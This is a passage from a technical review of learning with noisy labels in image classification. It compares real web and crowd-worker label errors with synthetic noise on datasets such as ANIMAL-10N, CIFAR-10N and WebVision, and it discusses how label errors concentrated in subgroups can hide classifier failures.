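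SSR+ also leads on the second test set, ILSVRC12, by one point or 25 images, which brings its total lead to 45 images out of 5,000. If each set had 250 images that only one of the two networks classified correctly, z for the two sets together would be 45/√500, or about 2.0. Two small leads in the same direction can therefore be convincing together even when neither is alone.

On ANIMAL-10N, the accuracies alone are enough to compare the same two methods. SSR+ scored 88.5% and Dynamic Loss 86.54%, a difference of 98 images. SSR+ got 575 images wrong and Dynamic Loss 673, so exactly one of them was right on at most 1,248 images. Even at that maximum, z is 2.8, so the SSR+ network was almost certainly better at matching ANIMAL-10N's labels.

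However, the paired test compares two trained networks, and a method can produce a better or worse network depending on its random start. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would need to train each one several times under the same protocol and publish every run's prediction for each test image. For ANIMAL-10N, each run's file would have 5,000 entries. Other researchers could then test any pair of methods without training anything.

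## How does real label noise differ from synthetic noise?

Two studies compared real and synthetic label noise at equal noise rates and reached opposite results. One used mislabelled images from web searches, as in WebVision, and found real errors less harmful than synthetic ones. The other found real errors more harmful, but it used mistakes by human annotators, as in ANIMAL-10N.

### Web errors at controlled rates

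WebVision's noise rate is fixed. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built datasets with real web errors at rates they chose. (Dynamic Loss, whose first author is also called Jiang, is by a different team.) Jiang and Huang's team started from two datasets with human-checked labels. Mini-ImageNet has 60,000 small training images in 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars has 8,144 training images in 196 classes, each a make, model and year.

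The researchers created synthetic noise by giving a share of the images random wrong labels, and web noise by keeping the labels and replacing a share of the images. At 20% web noise, one in five "ladybug" images is a picture that Google returned for that class but that shows something else, such as a fly.

They found most of these pictures by searching for class names, and the rest by searching with the training images. Three to five people judged whether each picture's label was correct and disagreed on only 11% of the pictures. About 67,000 of the 212,588 pictures had wrong labels. From these, the team made versions of both datasets with noise rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, plus matching versions with symmetric noise. Within each version, the noise rate is about the same in every class.

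At 40% noise, an Inception-ResNet-v2 with no special protection against wrong labels had these accuracies:

| Dataset and starting point | Symmetric, best epoch | Symmetric, last epoch | Web, best epoch | Web, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random start | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars, random start | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
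| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

In most of these comparisons, web noise lowered accuracy much less than synthetic noise did. For networks trained from random initialization on Stanford Cars, the best accuracy without noise was about 91%. At 40% noise, web noise lowered it by 13 points and symmetric noise by 50.

The exception is the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, where the difference between symmetric and web noise depends on when training stops. Even at 80% noise, its best accuracy was almost the same with symmetric noise (76.1%) as with web noise (76.3%). By the last epoch, accuracy had fallen to 19.7% with symmetric noise and 64.6% with web noise.

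The web pictures also differ in style from the original photographs, which might have helped the network tell them apart. Jiang and colleagues checked this by building versions entirely from web pictures, with both correct and wrong labels. For networks trained on Mini-ImageNet from random initialization, final accuracy across the ten noise rates had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, compared with 19.5 for symmetric noise. The difference in style therefore doesn't explain the result.

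### Do networks still learn shared patterns first?

Jiang and colleagues found that memorisation lowers test accuracy late in training much less with web noise than with symmetric noise. For the pretrained network on Stanford Cars at 50% noise, accuracy fell 14.7 points from its peak with symmetric noise but only 1.7 points with web noise. They concluded that stopping early may help less with web noise, and that networks trained on it may not learn patterns before they memorise labels.

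These figures support the conclusion about early stopping fairly directly, but not the one about patterns. The fall in accuracy measures how much harm later training does, not the order in which the network learned things. A network could learn what ladybugs look like, later memorise a thousand flies as "ladybug", and lose almost no accuracy because the test set contains no flies. Researchers could investigate the order by tracking how quickly the network fits the correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately.

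Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned seven ImageNet-trained architectures on the noisy datasets. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on web noise, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. Networks trained from random parameters showed no such correlation. The team recommends starting from a good network pretrained on clean data. The Mini-ImageNet result looks better than it should because the pretrained networks had already learned its 100 classes. Stanford Cars is better evidence, since nearly all of ImageNet's car classes are general types, such as convertible and minivan.

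### Errors by crowd workers

To study human mistakes, Wei and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, creating CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, so there are several versions of the labels. Taking one worker's label per image gives a noise rate of about 18%, and a majority vote gives 9%. The "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which gives 40%. No real project would end up with the "worst" labels, because choosing them requires knowing the correct ones. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per image, with a noise rate of 40%.

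For comparison, the team measured the transition matrix of the human labels and flipped the original labels at random according to it. The synthetic version therefore has the same noise rate and confuses the same classes equally often. Only the choice of which images get wrong labels is different. With plain training, a ResNet-34 had these accuracies:

| Labels | Noise rate | Human errors | Random flips, same matrix | Difference |
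|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.4 points |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 1.2 points |

On CIFAR-10, human labeling errors clearly did more harm than random flips. Majority-vote labels with 9% errors led to about the same accuracy as labels with random flips at a rate of 40%. On CIFAR-100, the difference was small enough to be due to variation between training runs.

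The networks also memorised human errors more readily than random flips. Wei and colleagues counted an image as memorised when the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. They attribute the difference to people mislabelling ambiguous images. A blurred truck that looks like a car is easy to learn as "automobile", whereas a clear picture of a truck with that label contradicts what the network has learned from other trucks. Mislabelling the blurred truck is also more likely to cause errors on new images, because the test set contains other blurred trucks.

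### What a transition matrix leaves out

The human and synthetic labels share the same transition matrix, so the matrix can't explain the four-to-nine-point difference on CIFAR-10. The matrix gives the share of trucks labelled "automobile" but not which trucks get that label.

Wei and colleagues tested whether labeling errors depend on the image. They used a network trained on clean labels to sort the images of each true class into five clusters of similar pictures, and counted how often the workers chose each label within each cluster. If errors depended only on the class, the workers would make each mistake at the same rate in all five clusters of deer, apart from chance differences.

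The clusters differed far more with human labels than with random flips (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). That p-value overstates the certainty, because the test repeated the comparison ten times with the same human labels. But the difference was also significant in every class except "automobile" when each of the ten was tested separately, so the conclusion seems safe.

On CIFAR-100N, only about half of the classes showed a significant difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that errors in the other half may depend only on the class. The test may instead have been too weak to detect a difference, since a CIFAR-100 cluster has only about 100 images, compared with about 1,000 in a CIFAR-10 cluster.

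A rough check using the CIFAR-10N noise rates suggests that mistakes are concentrated on some images, though only moderately. For 59.8% of the images, all three workers chose the correct label, compared with about 56% (0.828 × 0.819 × 0.824) expected if every image were equally easy to mislabel. Differences between classes or workers could explain part of this gap.

A transition matrix also averages over annotators, whose error rates can differ. The team divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten random batches. In one set of labels, where one worker labeled each image, the noise rate ranged from 12.9% to 28.2% across batches. Random batches of 5,000 images should be about equally difficult, so most of this variation must come from the workers. ANIMAL-10N's 15 students may have differed as much.

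Some "errors" are a second correct answer. In CIFAR-100, pictures of men holding flatfish have the official label "flatfish", but workers often labelled them "man". The matrix counts these labels as mistakes, just as it does when a snake is labelled "worm". Because it averages over each class, it also hides errors that are concentrated in one subpopulation, such as young animals.

### More realistic synthetic noise

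Researchers can make synthetic errors depend on the image by using imperfect networks to label the data. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a varied set of networks on part of a clean dataset and used their predictions as labels for the rest. These "rater" networks make more mistakes on difficult images, as people do, and researchers can control the noise rate by changing the training time.

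They compared the result with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Because people made mistakes only 4.8% of the time in CIFAR-10H, the team increased the weight of the wrong labels to match the simulated noise rates. For each image, they then measured the total variation distance between the human and simulated labels. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label frequencies, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. The averages were:

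| Noise rate | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent flips | Rater networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

The rater networks come closest to human labels at every noise rate, but their advantage over class-dependent flips is only 3% to 8%, and the margins of error overlap at the highest rate. Even a perfect simulator would not reach zero distance from the human labels, because each image had only ten simulated labels. The comparison may favour the rater networks, since the class-dependent flips used a transition matrix measured from those networks, not from people. A matrix measured from the human labels might have done as well as the rater networks.

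Other benchmarks imitate the mixture of errors found in web data. *EvidentialMix* (2020) lets researchers set the total noise rate ρ and the closed-set share of the errors ω. With ρ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, 6% of the training images have the label of another class in the dataset, and 24% come from outside the dataset. These rates are close to those found in the hand check of mini-WebVision. However, the outside images in such a benchmark are taken from another dataset, while the wrong images in a web search for a lizard have some connection to lizards.

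### Why do the two studies disagree?

The obvious explanation is that web errors are mostly open-set, meaning the image belongs to none of the dataset's classes, while human errors mostly confuse similar classes. A network that memorises a picture of a cat as "common iguana" loses little on mini-WebVision, because the test images include no cats. But if it learns to call blurred trucks cars, it will misclassify blurred trucks in the test set.

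Some evidence suggests that open-set errors do less harm than closed-set errors. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) added both types to an age-estimation dataset, and closed-set errors did considerably more damage. But "open-set" there meant that a person's true age fell outside the two age groups being compared, which is only loosely similar to a photo of a cat in a dataset of lizards.

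De Santana and Cordeiro tested the idea more directly by replacing CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images. They report 95.11% accuracy whether they replaced 30% or 60% of the images. The identical scores are suspicious because replacing 60% leaves far fewer correct images to learn from. Training on only the remaining correct images gave 90.98% in the 60% case. The same approach gave only 75.64% when half of the 60% were closed-set errors instead, although about 20,000 correct images should have remained both times. These results are too inconsistent to be strong evidence.

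Open-set errors can also reduce accuracy. Albert and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 20% closed-set and 20% open-set noise. For images that seemed to belong to none of the classes, their method replaced the label with roughly equal probabilities for every class. This raised the best accuracy from 68.1% to 70.5%, which suggests that the original labels had been lowering it somewhat.

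The two studies also used different synthetic noise. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, which labels a truck "frog" as often as "automobile". Wei and colleagues compared human errors with synthetic label flips that match the confusions people make. Human errors could therefore be worse than matched flips but still milder than symmetric noise.

The simulated errors of Gu and colleagues help here because they are all closed-set and are compared with symmetric noise. At equal noise rates, most methods did better with the simulated errors than with symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, but worse on two binary tasks. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. The team's explanation is that, with many classes, realistic errors stay among similar ones, so an oak labelled "maple" still helps a network tell trees from vehicles. With two classes, the errors fall on the images that define the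 boundary between the classes.

Realistic errors can therefore be milder than symmetric noise without being open-set, as long as there are many classes and the errors stay among similar ones. This may explain the large difference on Stanford Cars, where a Honda Civic seen from the side is easily mistaken for a Honda Accord. It also fits the class counts in the two studies, since Jiang and colleagues used 100 and 196 classes, while human errors were clearly harmful with ten classes but barely harmful with 100.

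Human annotators also confuse dissimilar classes. In CIFAR-100N, about 25% of all labels belong to the wrong broad group (such as "fish" or "people"), while only 15% name the wrong class within the correct group.

The open-set explanation is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers could sort the 67,000 mislabeled web pictures by whether they belong to another class in the dataset or to none, and train classifiers on each kind at the same noise rate. This would require new annotation, because the original annotators only judged whether each label was correct.

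### Where WebVision and ANIMAL-10N fit

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Main type of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-WebVision | Search queries | Open-set | Hand check of 6,000 images |
| Web versions of Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars | Image searches | Probably open-set | Examples, but no count |
| CIFAR-100N | One crowd worker per image | Closed-set, often across broad groups | Comparison with the original labels |
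| CIFAR-10N | Three crowd workers per image | Closed-set, mostly similar classes | Comparison with the original labels |
| ANIMAL-10N | One student per image | Probably closed-set, within animal pairs | How the developers built it |

Mini-WebVision is similar to the controlled web datasets because its images also come from Google searches for class names. The closed-set share may be larger in the full WebVision dataset. Label errors in web datasets are not always open-set. *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022) describes Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images from the web, as having only closed-set noise.

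The type of error affects which methods can help. Many methods try to replace a wrong label with the right one, but for an open-set image none of the available labels is right. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of house numbers added to CIFAR-10, where none of the ten labels fits them. Albert and colleagues use this lack of a correct label to explain why relabelling has brought only limited gains on web data.

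ANIMAL-10N is most like the majority-vote version of CIFAR-10N, which also has ten classes, human labels and a noise rate near 8%. Its errors probably fall within pairs of similar animals, so each pair resembles one of the two-class tasks on which realistic errors did more harm than random flips. Adding 8% symmetric noise to a clean animal dataset would therefore probably be an easier test than ANIMAL-10N. Not every finding from CIFAR-10N applies to ANIMAL-10N, because the students who labeled ANIMAL-10N had an hour's training, while the crowd workers who labeled CIFAR-10N were paid three cents for every ten images.

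### Do rankings on synthetic noise hold on real noise?

Wei and colleagues tested 18 methods, including plain training, on both human errors and flips with the same matrix. The rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from their scores, it is 0.92 for CIFAR-100N, 0.38 for the majority-vote version of CIFAR-10N and 0.00 for the "worst" version. Seven of the methods show how much the order changes on the "worst" version:

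| Method | Accuracy on human errors | Rank | Accuracy on random flips | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 1 | 93.6% | 1 |
| ELR+ | 91.1% | 2 | 87.4% | 2 |
| Co-teaching | 83.8% | 4 | 85.7% | 14 |
| ELR | 83.6% | 6 | 81.9% | 18 |
| GCE | 80.7% | 13 | 87.1% | 3 |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 16 | 86.9% | 5 |
| Plain training | 77.7% | 17 | 86.7% | 8 |

Some of these changes in rank are due to chance, since the methods ranked third to tenth on random flips are within half a point of each other. But forward correction, which adjusts the loss using an estimated transition matrix, beats Co-teaching by 1.1 points on random flips and loses to it by 4.0 on human errors. Both differences are well above the variation between runs. The same two methods rank highest on both kinds of noise, but the synthetic results here poorly predict how the other methods rank on human errors.

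Methods also rank differently with web noise than with synthetic noise. Jiang and colleagues compared seven methods on Mini-ImageNet, all trained from scratch. At 40% noise, MentorNet ranked second with symmetric noise but last with web noise, although all seven methods were within 2.2 points of each other there.

Between symmetric and web noise, the size of the methods' gains changed more than their ranking. At 50% noise, the team's own method, MentorMix, beat plain training by 16.3 points with symmetric noise and by 2.4 with web noise. On the web version with no wrong labels, it still beat plain training by 3.4 points. Its advantage on noisy web data may therefore come from better training in general, as with SURE on ANIMAL-10N, rather than from handling wrong labels.

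The gains are probably smaller partly because real errors are harder to detect. In *Is your noise correction noisy?*, Albert, Arazo and colleagues measured how well common signals, such as a high loss, separate wrong labels from correct ones. Their score, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best signals reached about 0.95 on CIFAR-100 with 40% flipped labels, but none got above about 0.7 on Mini-ImageNet with 40% web noise. The gap is large, although the two datasets differ in their images as well as their noise.

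Text classification shows a similar problem. *NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adds realistic errors to a collection of instructions by swapping in similar sentences from other categories. Under symmetric noise, three methods that use losses to find the correct labels, including Co-teaching, clearly beat plain training. They helped little or not at all with the realistic errors, because the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled sentences overlapped. As with the web images, plain training did better under the realistic errors than under symmetric noise.

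The most recent comparison, by de Santana and Cordeiro, covers a different task, which is repairing a trained network after someone has identified the wrong labels. The best of their five methods depended on the noise. MUNBa, which balances forgetting the wrong labels against keeping what the network learned from the correct ones, did best with 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. With instance-dependent noise, a simpler method usually did best. It gives the mislabelled images random new labels and trains briefly on the whole dataset. This method also came first, with 73.1%, on Food-101N, a set of 310,000 web photographs of food with natural errors. Instance-dependent noise thus predicted the best method on real data better than heavy symmetric noise did, but the Food-101N result comes from a single run of each method.

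## Can a dataset with equal class sizes hide groups on which a classifier fails?

A dataset with equal class sizes can hide groups on which a classifier fails, because label errors may still be unevenly spread within a class. Human labeling errors often depend on the image, as Wei and colleagues found in CIFAR-10N. If enough of a class's label errors fall on one kind of image, a network can learn the wrong label for those images and still score well on average.

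### What "balanced" can mean

ANIMAL-10N has classes of nearly equal size, but equal sizes and equal noise rates across the subpopulations within a class matter just as much. In the wolf class, for example, this would mean that there are as many pups as adults and that annotators mislabel both at the same rate.

A dataset can have any of these without the others. A class of 5,000 wolves could consist of 4,500 adults and 500 pups, with 8% of the labels wrong in each group. It could instead have 2,500 of each, with 2% of the labels wrong among the adults and 14% among the pups.

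| Dataset | Equal class sizes | Equal subpopulation sizes | Equal noise rates across subpopulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL-10N | Nearly | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Mini-WebVision, training images | No (462 to 3,134) | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Mini-WebVision, test images | Yes (50 each) | Very unlikely | Unknown |
| CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad classes | Yes | Yes, for its 100 fine classes | Roughly, since few labels are wrong |

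Among the search results that make up ANIMAL-10N, clear pictures of adults in daylight almost certainly outnumber pictures of young animals or night scenes.

Gu and colleagues varied the class sizes in two binary classification tasks while keeping the total number of images fixed. Wrong labels reduced the networks' accuracy more when the classes were more unequal. ANIMAL-10N avoids this problem because its classes are equal in size, but that doesn't prevent imbalance between groups within a class.

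### How 8% noise can ruin one group

Suppose that 10% of the wolves and 10% of the coyotes are pups, which are hard to tell apart, and that every labelling error swaps the two species. If the noise rate is h among the pups and r among the adults, the overall rate is 8% whenever

$$0.1\,h + 0.9\,r = 0.08$$

The rate of wrong labels could be 8% among both pups and adults, or it could be 53% among the pups and 3% among the adults. In a class of 5,000 images, the second case would mean wrong labels on 265 of the 500 pups and 135 of the 4,500 adults.

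In that case, most wolf pups are labelled "coyote" and most coyote pups "wolf". A classifier that agrees with as many labels as possible must therefore misclassify every pup. Its accuracy is 0% on the pups and 100% on the adults, or 90% overall. The table shows the classifier that best fits the labels for four ways of dividing the same 8%:

| Noise among pups | Noise among adults | Accuracy on pups | Average accuracy | Agreement with the noisy labels |
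|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| 53% | 3% | 0% | 90% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 98.0% |

The change comes when more than half of the pups' labels are wrong, as they were for the wolves photographed at dusk.

If the test labels contain the same errors, as they probably do in ANIMAL-10N, the failing classifier scores 92.6% at 53% noise, slightly above a perfect classifier's 92.0%. Scoring the pups separately wouldn't reveal the failure either, because the perfect classifier would get 47% and the failing one 53%.

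A real network would probably not reach 0% on the pups, because 265 wrong labels against 235 correct ones is close to an even split. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* describes a more typical case, in which a network fits all its training labels and repeats their errors on new images at about the same rates. If this holds within each group, the network's accuracy is 47% on the pups and 97% on the adults. With 8% noise in both groups, it would be 92% on each. Overall accuracy is 92% in both cases, but accuracy on the pups differs by 45 points.

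### Why symmetric or pair noise can't do this

When researchers add 8% symmetric or pair noise, an image of a wolf pup has the same 92% chance of keeping its correct label as an image of an adult wolf. "Wolf" is therefore the most common label in any sizeable group of wolf images, however hard the wolves are to recognise.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric* proves a general version of this. It assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that each class's most frequent label is the correct one. If a perfect classifier exists, no classifier can then agree with more than 1 − ε of the noisy labels, where ε is the noise rate, and only a perfect classifier reaches that limit. The paper also gives a bound for classifiers that come close:

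$$1 - A \le \frac{(1-\varepsilon) - \tilde{A}}{\min_{i \ne j}(T_{ii} - T_{ij})}$$

Here A is the classifier's true accuracy and Ã is its agreement with the noisy labels. For 8% pair noise, the denominator is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, so a classifier whose agreement is one percentage point below the maximum misclassifies at most 1.2% of images.

The classifier that fails on every pup agrees with 92.6% of the labels, above the 92% limit. This is possible only because the errors depend on the animal's age as well as its species. A method's success on symmetric or pair noise is therefore no evidence that it would cope with such a group.

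The theorem describes unlimited data, but in very small groups chance alone can make most labels wrong. With 8% symmetric noise, a group of three images has at least two wrong labels about 1.8% of the time. In a group of 500, it is practically impossible for most labels to be wrong.

### The network must be able to recognise the group

Concentrated errors do this kind of damage only if the network can distinguish the group from the rest of its class. If it couldn't distinguish pups from adults, it would effectively be learning from one group of wolves with 8% wrong labels, and it would predict "wolf" for both.

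Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested this on breast X-rays that a network had to classify as low or high density. They changed labels from high to low density in one group at a time, for 30% of that group's patients in the less extreme of the two high-density categories. The groups were scanner brands in some experiments, which a network could identify perfectly from the images, and random thirds of the dataset in others, which it could not identify at all.

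When the errors were in the Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the dataset, the share of high-density Fujifilm images that the network recognised fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. For the other two brands, it fell by less than one percentage point. When the errors were in a random third, the share recognised fell by less than one percentage point in all three groups.

These results used a decision threshold chosen on correctly labelled images. When the validation labels had the same errors as the training labels, recognition fell to about 83% in all three random groups. When the label errors were in the largest brand, Hologic, recognition for that brand fell to 51.8%.

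The Fujifilm result is notable because fewer than half of the affected group's labels were wrong. One likely reason for it is that all brands shared a threshold. The false positive rate for Fujifilm also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so the network now classified too few Fujifilm images as high-density. A separate threshold for Fujifilm might have recovered part of the loss.

### Hidden groups in other datasets

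In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use "hidden stratification" for unrecognised groups within a class that can affect training, measured performance and clinical outcomes. They first demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-100, whose 20 broad classes each contain five subclasses of equal size. They trained a network only on the broad labels and measured its accuracy on each subclass.

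Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points below the average for its broad class. When the researchers randomly reassigned subclass labels within each broad class, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance doesn't explain most of the original variance. This dataset has equal classes, equal subclasses and few wrong labels. Even a dataset with every kind of balance in the first table can therefore have unequal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others.

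The team then made one subclass at a time smaller or noisier:

| Change to the subclass's training images | Dolphins | Their broad class | Mountains | Their broad class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| 75% removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| 25% given random wrong labels | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Three-quarters of the mountain images kept their correct label, but accuracy on mountains still fell by 17 points. So accuracy on a group can fall sharply even when most of its labels are correct. The effect on dolphins was much smaller, and two subclasses are too few to show what is typical.

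Uneven label quality also occurs naturally. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a radiologist's review found that 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease had been labelled abnormal. A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 on degenerative disease, even though this was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality examined, making up 43% of the abnormal cases. The rarest, implanted metal, had the best AUC (0.98) because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

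The chest X-ray results show a different cause. About 80% of the test images of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, showed a chest drain used to treat it. The network's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without, so it had probably learned to look for the drain. A network trained on ANIMAL-10N could likewise learn to rely on the background if, say, most of the hamsters were in cages and most of the guinea pigs were on grass. It would then fail on hamsters on grass even if every label were correct.

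Automatic searches find some of these groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the network's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same search largely missed degenerative disease, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proposes GEORGE, a method that measures and reduces differences in performance between subclasses without needing subclass labels. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an automatic search to find a group on which the network performed poorly, and many images in that group showed pacemakers. Training the network to reduce its error on the worst group raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%.

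### Why the usual remedies help some groups more than others

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses a simplified dataset in which an image appears *l* times among *n* training images, each time with a separately drawn label. The copies represent nearly identical photographs. If a network memorises these labels, the loss in overall accuracy is at least proportional to *l*²/*n*² times the image's noise rate. Label errors on common kinds of image therefore reduce accuracy the most, but they are also the easiest to repair.

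Loss correction shows why. This method uses the transition matrix to undo the expected effect of the noise. With two classes and the same noise rate *e* for both, it is equivalent to replacing *p*, the share of an image's labels that are correct, with

$$p' = \frac{p-e}{1-2e}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. At 20% noise, an image with four correct labels out of five goes from *p* = 0.8 to 1, which is a complete repair. An image with only two correct labels out of five goes from 0.4 to 0.33, which is worse than no correction. In this setting, loss correction strengthens whichever label is in the majority.

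If an image has five labels, most of them are wrong about 6% of the time at 20% noise and about 32% of the time at 40% noise. If it has 500 labels, this practically never happens at either rate. Liu adds that rare images may have higher noise rates because people find them harder to recognise. Their labels would then also be harder to correct.

Liu reaches a similar result for peer loss, which subtracts the loss for a random image paired with another random image's label. This pushes the network towards confident predictions, usually of the correct class for common images but not reliably for rare ones. Label smoothing, which mixes each label with equal probabilities for all classes, is safer than loss correction when most of an image's few labels are wrong.

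The theory assumes that the network treats each kind of image separately, whereas real networks learn shared patterns. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023) later measured the effects on real networks in *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*. They made CIFAR-100's classes unequal, with the largest 100 times the size of the smallest, and added 20% symmetric noise. They then compared each method with plain training, class by class, on a clean and balanced test set.

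Label smoothing improved accuracy on most of the classes where plain training scored above 50%, but scored close to zero on many of the weaker ones. Peer loss did roughly the opposite, often lowering accuracy on the stronger classes. If the weaker classes are mostly the rare ones, this is nearly the reverse of what Liu's theory suggests. In both papers, these methods affect groups unequally, but the groups that do worse are different.

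Wei and colleagues also studied groups smaller than a class. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet to turn each CIFAR-10 image into a list of numbers, and grouped similar images with k-means clustering. They removed one small cluster from the unequal training set and retrained the network. For the clusters they show, removing a cluster changed accuracy on the other groups more when the labels were noisy than when they were clean.

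### Penalising unequal accuracy

To reduce these differences, Wei and colleagues add a fairness regulariser, a penalty for groups whose accuracy is far from the average. For group *i*, the distance is

$$\text{Dist}_i = \left| P(f(X)=\tilde{Y} \mid G=i) - P(f(X)=\tilde{Y}) \right|$$

where *f(X)* is the network's prediction, *Ỹ* the noisy label and *G* the group. The training loss becomes the ordinary loss plus λ times the sum of these distances. In practice, the method compares the average probability given to the noisy label in each group with the overall average, because the training procedure can't work directly with counts of correct answers.

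Wei and colleagues formed groups in two ways. They either ran k-means with as many clusters as classes, or used the predictions of a network pretrained on ImageNet to divide the images into a large and a small group, usually at a ratio of about five to one. They added the penalty to six training methods on unequal versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with synthetic noise. With two groups, the penalty significantly improved 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. With k-means, it improved only four. They suggest that 100 clusters are too many for batches of 128 images, which contain only about 1.3 images per cluster.

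The penalty uses noisy labels, so in the example with the pups it would be larger for a perfect classifier than for one that misclassifies every pup. With 53% of the pups' labels and 3% of the adults' wrong, the perfect classifier agrees with 47% of the pups' labels and 97% of the adults', so the two distances are 45 and 5 points. For the other classifier, they are 39.6 and 4.4 points. The paper's theoretical argument rules this case out by assuming that, in every group, fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

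Wei and colleagues also tested the two-group version on human errors, using CIFAR-20N. They trained on human labels for CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes and averaged the test accuracy over the 100 fine classes. About 25% of these human labels are wrong. They combined the regulariser with plain training and with logit adjustment, which changes the network's class scores to compensate for unequal class sizes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class or group divided by that of the smallest.

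| Imbalance ratio | Method | CIFAR-20N | With regulariser | ANIMAL-10N | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Plain training | 60.08% | 61.24% | 71.18% | 72.04% |
| 10 | Logit adjustment | 58.98% | 59.89% | 67.78% | 69.64% |
| 50 | Plain training | 50.83% | 51.93% | 52.60% | 51.88% |
| 50 | Logit adjustment | 46.83% | 47.00% | 56.28% | 62.18% |
| 100 | Plain training | 45.64% | 46.70% | 42.64% | 45.28% |
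| 100 | Logit adjustment | 40.80% | 41.09% | 13.06% | 48.30% |

The gains on CIFAR-20N are consistent but small, at most 1.2 points. On ANIMAL-10N, the changes range from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 35. The 35-point gain is the least informative, because its baseline of 13.06% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten animals and probably comes from a failed training run. At that ratio, the lead over plain training plus the regulariser is only three points. The scores are the best test accuracies reached during training, and the table doesn't report variation between runs.

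Logit adjustment also does badly in other studies of noisy, unequal data. Chen and colleagues, who study images from rare classes mislabelled as common ones, made the class sizes in CIFAR-10 moderately unequal and added 10% noise of this kind. Logit adjustment scored 65.4%, ten points below plain training. The method relies on class sizes, which wrong labels distort.

None of this tests for groups already hidden in ANIMAL-10N. Wei and colleagues created the imbalance by discarding images. At a ratio of 100, this would leave about 12,400 of the 50,000 training images, with only 50 in the smallest class. They report only average accuracy on ANIMAL-10N, so the regulariser could have raised it without helping the worst group. The CIFAR-20N figure is also an average, and it equals ordinary accuracy because the 100 test groups are the same size.

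Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, study a situation closer to the one with the pups, in which each group has its own noise rate and only some groups contain errors. They found that an earlier method, which corrects an image's label by comparing the image with similar ones, can lose a lot of worst-group accuracy when the errors are concentrated in minority groups, even if the overall noise rate is moderate. If most wolf pups are labelled "coyote", a mislabelled pup's nearest neighbours are likely to have the same wrong label. The paper's own method avoids this comparison, but it needs a validation set with clean labels and known groups.

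### Are there such groups in ANIMAL-10N or WebVision?

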